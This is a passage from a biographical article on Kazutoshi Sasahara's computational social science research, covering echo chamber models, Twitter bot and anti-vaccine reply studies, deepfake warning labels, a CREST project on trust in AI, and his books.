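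The effect of echo chambers on opinions is also in doubt. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, found that like-minded sources supplied most of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020, although little of it was political. When they reduced such content by about a third for 23,377 users around the presidential election, they found no measurable effect on polarisation, extremity of views or belief in false claims. This is a problem for an account in which people's opinions follow what they see on screen, but it does not refute the model. The fitted influence of 0.015 means that a user closes only 1.5% of the gap at each update, and a few months may be too short to see slow changes.

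*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models of this type, concludes that echo chambers tend to accompany polarisation rather than cause it. Simpler mechanisms, such as influence and the preference for similar people, produce both. This is consistent with Sasahara's model, in which the camps and the separate networks develop at the same time.

The model also cannot show that echo chambers spread fake news, because its messages carry opinions that cannot be true or false. The team discussed the link only as a possibility, suggesting for example that repeated messages might make people more confident in a conspiracy theory and that familiar surroundings might make an invented story seem new. They also cited an experiment in which exchanging information within like-minded groups made people more accurate and less polarised. Shaw provides more direct evidence for the link in *Quantifying Echo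 Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, a study of a 2018 change to Facebook's algorithm, which concluded that design choices that increase echo chambers amplify misinformation.

### Proposed remedies

Sasahara and his co-authors doubted that platforms could solve the problem by showing people more opposing content, because people may disregard it. They made these suggestions instead:

- Platforms could stop recommending contacts in ways that close so many triads, or could choose the friends of friends whose opinions differ most.
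- They could offer milder alternatives to unfollowing, such as a "snooze" button or a way to block only some types of post.
- They could warn users who are about to unfollow their only source of a certain kind of information.

In the model, better recommendations would only delay segregation, because it happens even when contacts are chosen at random. The suggestions about unfollowing address the cause more directly, but they would have to work very well, because a little unfollowing is enough to cause segregation. The team wanted researchers to test any such measure on real users before platforms adopted it. Sasahara later worked on his own prototypes for weakening echo chambers.

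Sasahara later returned to recommendations in *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026), which simulated 500 users who see recommended posts alongside those of the people they follow. It measured polarisation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this time applied to the distances between users' opinions. When the platform recommended people with many shared contacts, opinions typically moved apart before the network split. When it recommended posts close to a user's current opinion, the network split first, and polarisation came later but ended up stronger.

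Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that the right remedy depends on the stage a network has reached. They say platforms should first change which content they recommend, and later concentrate on the connections between users. The 2021 model came with no such advice about timing. The new advice also rests on simulation, and to follow it, a platform would first need a way to tell which stage its users had reached.

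## Misinformation studies, countermeasures and books

The echo chamber model does not cover false claims, so Sasahara needed other data to study misinformation. The COVID-19 pandemic provided it through a flood of claims about the virus, many of them false, which the World Health Organization called an "infodemic". Sasahara and his colleagues collected English and Japanese tweets about the virus from February 2020 and used them to examine how social bots behaved around conspiracy theories and how opponents of vaccination treated other users.

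### Bots and conspiracy theories

Xu and Sasahara (2020), in *Characterizing the roles of bots during the COVID-19 infodemic on Twitter*, started with about 280 million English tweets posted between February 20 and May 31, 2020. The study, published in a journal in 2021, examined four topics: the WHO, Donald Trump and two conspiracy theories. One theory linked 5G phone networks to the virus, and the other claimed that Bill Gates wanted to use compulsory vaccination as a pretext for implanting tracking chips in people.

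The researchers first sorted users by the websites they shared, using a list of 893 unreliable sites and a list of 32 reliable ones (30 news outlets and the journals *Nature* and *Science*). They labelled a user "non-credible" on a topic if the user retweeted links to unreliable sites but never to reliable ones, and "credible" if the user did the reverse. They did not label users who shared both kinds of link or neither.

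They then separated bots from humans with Botometer, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, on a scale from 0 to 1, from about 1,200 features such as its profile, contacts and posting times. They counted accounts that scored 0.54 or more as bots.

Each topic's retweet network had two dense clusters with few ties between them. In the WHO network, for example, one cluster contained mainstream outlets such as Reuters and the other right-wing media. The table shows the share of bots among the labelled users.

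| Topic | Users in network | Non-credible bots | Credible bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 1,125,251 | 3.2% | 23.5% |
| Bill Gates | 94,584 | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| WHO | 88,719 | 3.8% | 19.7% |
| 5G | 67,523 | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Most of the labelled bots therefore shared links to reliable sources. Bots received fewer retweets than humans on average, although a few non-credible bots received as many as popular human accounts.

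Xu and Sasahara nevertheless conclude that the non-credible bots were "non-negligible", partly because of the accounts they retweeted. They call these bots "parasitic" because the bots gathered around well-known right-leaning accounts, such as that of the website Daily Caller. Trump's own account was an exception, with 199 retweets from credible bots and 29 from non-credible ones in a combined network for all four topics.

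The other main evidence is timing. On the Bill Gates topic, the daily number of retweets by non-credible bots rose and fell with the number by non-credible humans (a correlation of 0.91), but not with the number by credible humans (0.04). For the WHO, the two correlations were 0.84 and 0.15. For Trump, both were high (0.96 and 0.82), probably because everyone was reacting to the same news.

Shared news could explain the other correlations too. Bots and people who follow the same outlets tend to retweet on the same days, even if neither influences the other. To show that bots made false claims spread further, researchers would need to estimate what would have happened without them. They might, for example, compare the spread of similar claims before and after Twitter removed a large group of bots. Xu and Sasahara write that the bots were "probably" amplifying what humans spread, and they found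 no evidence of coordinated action.

The measurements also have problems. Between 16% and 18% of the users on each topic had no bot score. Twitter had since suspended some of these accounts, so the worst offenders may be missing. To check the bot labels, the researchers asked two people to classify 200 accounts independently. The two agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that they agreed with Botometer.

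Xu and Sasahara continued this line of work with four other researchers in a 2025 article in *EPJ Data Science*. It compares how humans and bots interacted in English, Japanese and German during the war in Ukraine, and covers Reddit as well as Twitter.

### Hostile replies about vaccines

In *Aggressive behaviour of anti-vaxxers and their toxic replies in English and Japanese* (2022), Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues, with Sasahara as last author, studied replies on Twitter. They chose replies because these can reach people who would never follow the sender, whereas retweets mostly circulate among people who already agree. They used tweets from February to December 2020 that mentioned both COVID-19 and vaccines, 8.6 million in English and 2.0 million in Japanese. Only 3.4% of the English tweets and 2.6% of the Japanese ones were replies.

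To find the opponents of vaccination, the researchers linked users who had retweeted one another at least twice and removed those with few links. An algorithm then divided the remaining 47,135 English and 12,017 Japanese users into clusters. The five largest were similar in both languages, and the researchers read the most popular tweets and accounts in each to label them pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine, left, right and neutral. The anti-vaccine cluster contained 12% of the English users and 20% of the Japanese users, slightly more than the pro-vaccine cluster in each case. The neutral cluster was mostly news media.

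Google's Perspective tool then rated the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1. The main findings were as follows:

- Anti-vaccine users replied more often than any other group. Most of their replies went to one another, but they also sent the most replies to other clusters (in Japanese, the right sent about as many).
- Their main targets outside their own cluster were neutral accounts, especially those of news media and politicians. They seldom replied to pro-vaccine users.
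- Their replies to other clusters were more toxic than their replies to one another, and more toxic than those that pro-vaccine and neutral users sent to other clusters.
- In English, their most toxic replies went to the right, although the two clusters were close together in the retweet network. Many of these replies told the Trump administration not to distribute the vaccine.

Accounts with many followers tended to receive the most toxic replies. In English, some small pro-vaccine accounts also received very toxic replies, but the researchers did not find this in Japanese. The link with followers was weak and may be partly a product of the method, because the researchers used only the most toxic reply each account received. Popular accounts probably receive more replies, so their most toxic one is likely to be worse even if the average is no different.

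Translation also weakens the comparison between languages. The researchers could use Perspective only in English, so they machine-translated the Japanese replies before rating them. Rudeness in Japanese often depends on verb endings and forms of address, which a translation can easily lose. Comparing groups within one language is safer than comparing toxicity between the two.

Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that toxic replies may make readers more hesitant about vaccines, and they cite earlier research on the effects of emotional messages. They did not measure this themselves; their data record who replied to whom and in what tone, but not whether any reader's opinion changed. The data also end in December 2020, before Japan began vaccinating.

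In 2024, Miyazaki, Sasahara and three others examined comments on anti-vaccine YouTube videos. According to the study's abstract in the Institute of Science Tokyo profile, toxic comments with many likes tended to come before more fearful comments. This order makes it more plausible that the toxic comments increased the fear in later ones, but a frightening video could produce both kinds of comment.

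Miyazaki and colleagues recommend that platforms show replies to prominent accounts lower down or after a delay, rather than ban them. They also want fact-checking organisations to write practical guidelines for people who receive toxic replies. Both proposals are cautious enough to be reasonable without proof of harm, although a delay would affect civil critics as well as abusive ones.

### Dictionaries for Japanese text

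Sasahara has also helped build tools that work directly on Japanese text, such as the Japanese Moral Foundations Dictionary of 2019. It sorts words according to a theory that moral judgement rests on five basic concerns, including fairness and authority.

In 2021 Akiko Matsuo, Baofa Du and Sasahara compared people's tweets with their answers to a questionnaire about the five concerns. How strongly people endorsed fairness and authority predicted how often they used moral words of all five kinds. The words people tweet are therefore related to the values they report, but someone who often tweets words about one concern, such as loyalty, does not necessarily care most about it.

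The same year, Sasahara and others applied the dictionary to tweets about people who bought up masks and toilet paper to resell during the pandemic. They combined it with a Japanese version of a standard psychological dictionary, which he had developed with Tasuku Igarashi and Shimpei Okuda. According to the abstract, different products provoked different emotions, and the researchers could identify which moral rules people thought the resellers had broken.

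### Prototypes for more varied connections

Sasahara told Nagoya University that he hoped to develop technology "that facilitates diverse connections". He had begun this work in December 2016, while still in Indiana, with a grant from JST's PRESTO programme. JST describes the aim as finding new principles for social networks, based on "multidimensional weak ties". In sociology, weak ties are links between acquaintances rather than close friends, and they often connect groups that otherwise have little contact. "Multidimensional" presumably means that people can be far apart in one respect and close in another. For example, two people who vote for opposing parties may support the same baseball team, and a platform could introduce them through baseball.

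The first prototype with a recorded name is Polyphony, a social network designed to encourage varied connections. Sasahara presented it in June 2020 with Bruno Toshio Sugano and three others. In September 2023 he spoke at Stanford University on breaking up echo chambers with a "sound-based nudge". A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding anything.

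As of October 2025, the Institute of Science Tokyo profile listed no research paper from either prototype, so it is unclear whether either changes whom people follow or what they read. The echo chamber model also suggests that people can unfollow the varied contacts they are given, so a network like Polyphony would have to give users a reason to keep those contacts.

### Warning labels on deepfakes

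In experiments with warning labels, Sasahara studied whether people share dubious images or videos. The experiments grew out of the JST deepfake project, which ran from December 2020 to March 2026. Researchers at NII developed the project's detector, and Sasahara's group studied how to use it on social media.

Sasahara described one experiment to Tokyo Tech in September 2024. About 300 online participants saw deepfake and genuine images in random order. An AI issued a warning when it classified an image as a deepfake, and the researchers recorded how participants responded. He said that the timing, frequency and form of the warnings had "a significant impact" on curbing the spread of deepfakes.

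An experiment like this can provide evidence about causes, which the Twitter studies lack, because the researchers decide who sees which warning. But Sasahara did not say how large the effect was, or which timing and frequency worked best. If the researchers divided the 300 people among several kinds of warning, each group would have been fairly small. People may also share less carefully on a real platform, where they scroll quickly and nobody is studying them.

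At a computational social science conference in July 2025, Jiayu Chen, Sugano, Igarashi and Sasahara presented further work on when and how often to show warning labels on dubious videos. In September, Sasahara and Chen gave another talk on labels at a trust and safety conference, with "unintended consequences" in its title. One possible consequence is that people who see warnings on some fakes start to assume that everything without a warning is genuine. Another is that they stop noticing warnings that appear too often.

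Even with better labels, a detector can only show whether software made or altered an image, not whether the accompanying claim is true. It would not flag a genuine photograph of a flood with the wrong date and place, but it would flag a harmless joke made with AI.

### Trust, AI and the K Program

Since October 2025, Sasahara has led "Trust-Oriented Social AI Design for Overcoming an Uncertain Society", a project in CREST, a JST programme for team research. JST lists it with related CREST projects on the page *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System*. His main collaborators are Igarashi, a psychologist at Nagoya University, and Isao Echizen of NII.

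The project's premise is that fake news damages trust between people as well as distorting their beliefs about particular events. The researchers want to develop a theory for designing AI that people and society can trust. Its central concept is "trust readiness", which the AI is supposed to estimate and adjust. JST's outline does not define the term, but it presumably refers to how prepared a person is to trust someone or something in a given situation. After the project's kick-off meeting in autumn 2025, Sasahara wrote on Bluesky that the task was now to develop the concept and turn it into technology.

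The planned system for adjusting people's readiness to trust could make them more willing to trust accurate information, but also a false claim, a product or the AI itself. More trust is useful only when the source deserves it, so the researchers will need to measure whether people get better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. They will also have to settle who decides which way to adjust trust, and whether users can see the adjustment or switch it off.

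In the 2024 interview with Tokyo Tech, Sasahara said that his team planned to pass the results of the deepfake project on to the K Program, a Cabinet Office scheme for research on key technologies. By autumn 2025, his research on fake news, which began with an American election, had become part of a discussion about national security. That autumn he announced a talk on the K Program at CYDEF, a cyber defence conference, about analysing how misinformation and disinformation spread online and what effects they have.

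### Books

Sasahara's best-known book is *フェイクニュースを科学する* ("The Science of Fake News"), which Kagaku Dojin published in December 2018. Its subtitle refers to the spread of rumours, conspiracy theories and propaganda. An expanded edition of 206 pages, 14 more than the original, followed in July 2021. He later admitted to Nagoya University that when the publisher sent a second reminder about the deadline, he had said the book was almost finished, although he had not yet written a single chapter.

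He wrote shorter pieces on the subject for general readers. In 2021 he wrote about fake news and the evolution of the "information ecosystem", meaning the people, media and platforms that produce and pass on information. In 2022 he published articles on cognitive bias, effective countermeasures and nudges that might prevent division on social media.

PHP Institute published *ディープフェイクの衝撃* ("The Impact of Deepfakes") in February 2023. By then his group had been studying deepfakes for more than a year. Dilrukshi Gamage had presented a review of research on their social effects in October 2021, and she and Sasahara had analysed how people discussed them on Reddit and Twitter. The book's subtitle refers to both the destruction and the creation that AI brings. A book he wrote with Echizen and four others, which Maruzen scheduled for January 2026, has a similar outlook, with a subtitle that translates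 as "towards living with generative AI".

His other books are mostly collaborations:

| Year | Book | Sasahara's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Japanese translation of *Being There* | Co-translator |
| January 2021 | *計算社会科学入門*, an introduction to computational social science | One of 14 authors |
| August 2021 | A study of enthusiasm among Japanese baseball fans | One of three authors |
| March 2023 | A book on online opinion manipulation and digital influence operations | One of eight authors |
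| December 2023 | Japanese translation of Filippo Menczer's *A First Course in Network Science* | Co-translator |
| October 2024 | A book on where the divisions in Japanese society lie | Chapter on moral values |

### Views on fake news and deepfakes

Sasahara gave his fullest recent account of misinformation in the September 2024 interview with Tokyo Tech. Rumours and propaganda are old, he said, but social media now spread information faster and more widely, and generative AI now makes it easy to produce fakes that people cannot distinguish from reality. Both build on what he called "our natural tendency to see what we want to see". In his view, fakes work because they exploit prejudices, cognitive biases and emotions such as anger and sympathy.

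He concluded from this that reason and education alone cannot solve the problem, and that technology to support people's judgement is "essential". The first claim is stronger than the second, because teaching people to check facts may not help much in the moment if they share a false story out of anger. But it does not follow that technology will do better, and the only evidence he offered in the interview was the experiment with 300 people. He has not given up on education himself, and in November 2023 he taught a public class at Waseda University on how to avoid being fooled by fake news and deepfakes.

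At a Keio law symposium in December 2024, three speakers discussed conspiracy theories as symbols, the conditions and laws that affect disinformation, and emotion as one of its sources. In his comment on the symposium, Sasahara called all three perspectives important and wanted researchers to connect them. His view fits poorly with a purely technical remedy, since a deepfake detector does not reduce the appeal of a conspiracy theory. The CREST project on trust, which includes social psychology, is closer to what he asked for.

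In autumn 2025 he announced a study of how posts about the election for governor of Hyogo prefecture spread on X (formerly Twitter). He and six colleagues were to present it at a network science conference in 2026. He also appears regularly in the Japanese media, although years earlier, after a programme with the journalist Akira Ikegami, he had decided that he "was not suited for TV". Researchmap lists an online feature on fake news with the comedian Kenshiro Kawanishi in December 2025 and a television special on how not to be fooled in January 2026.
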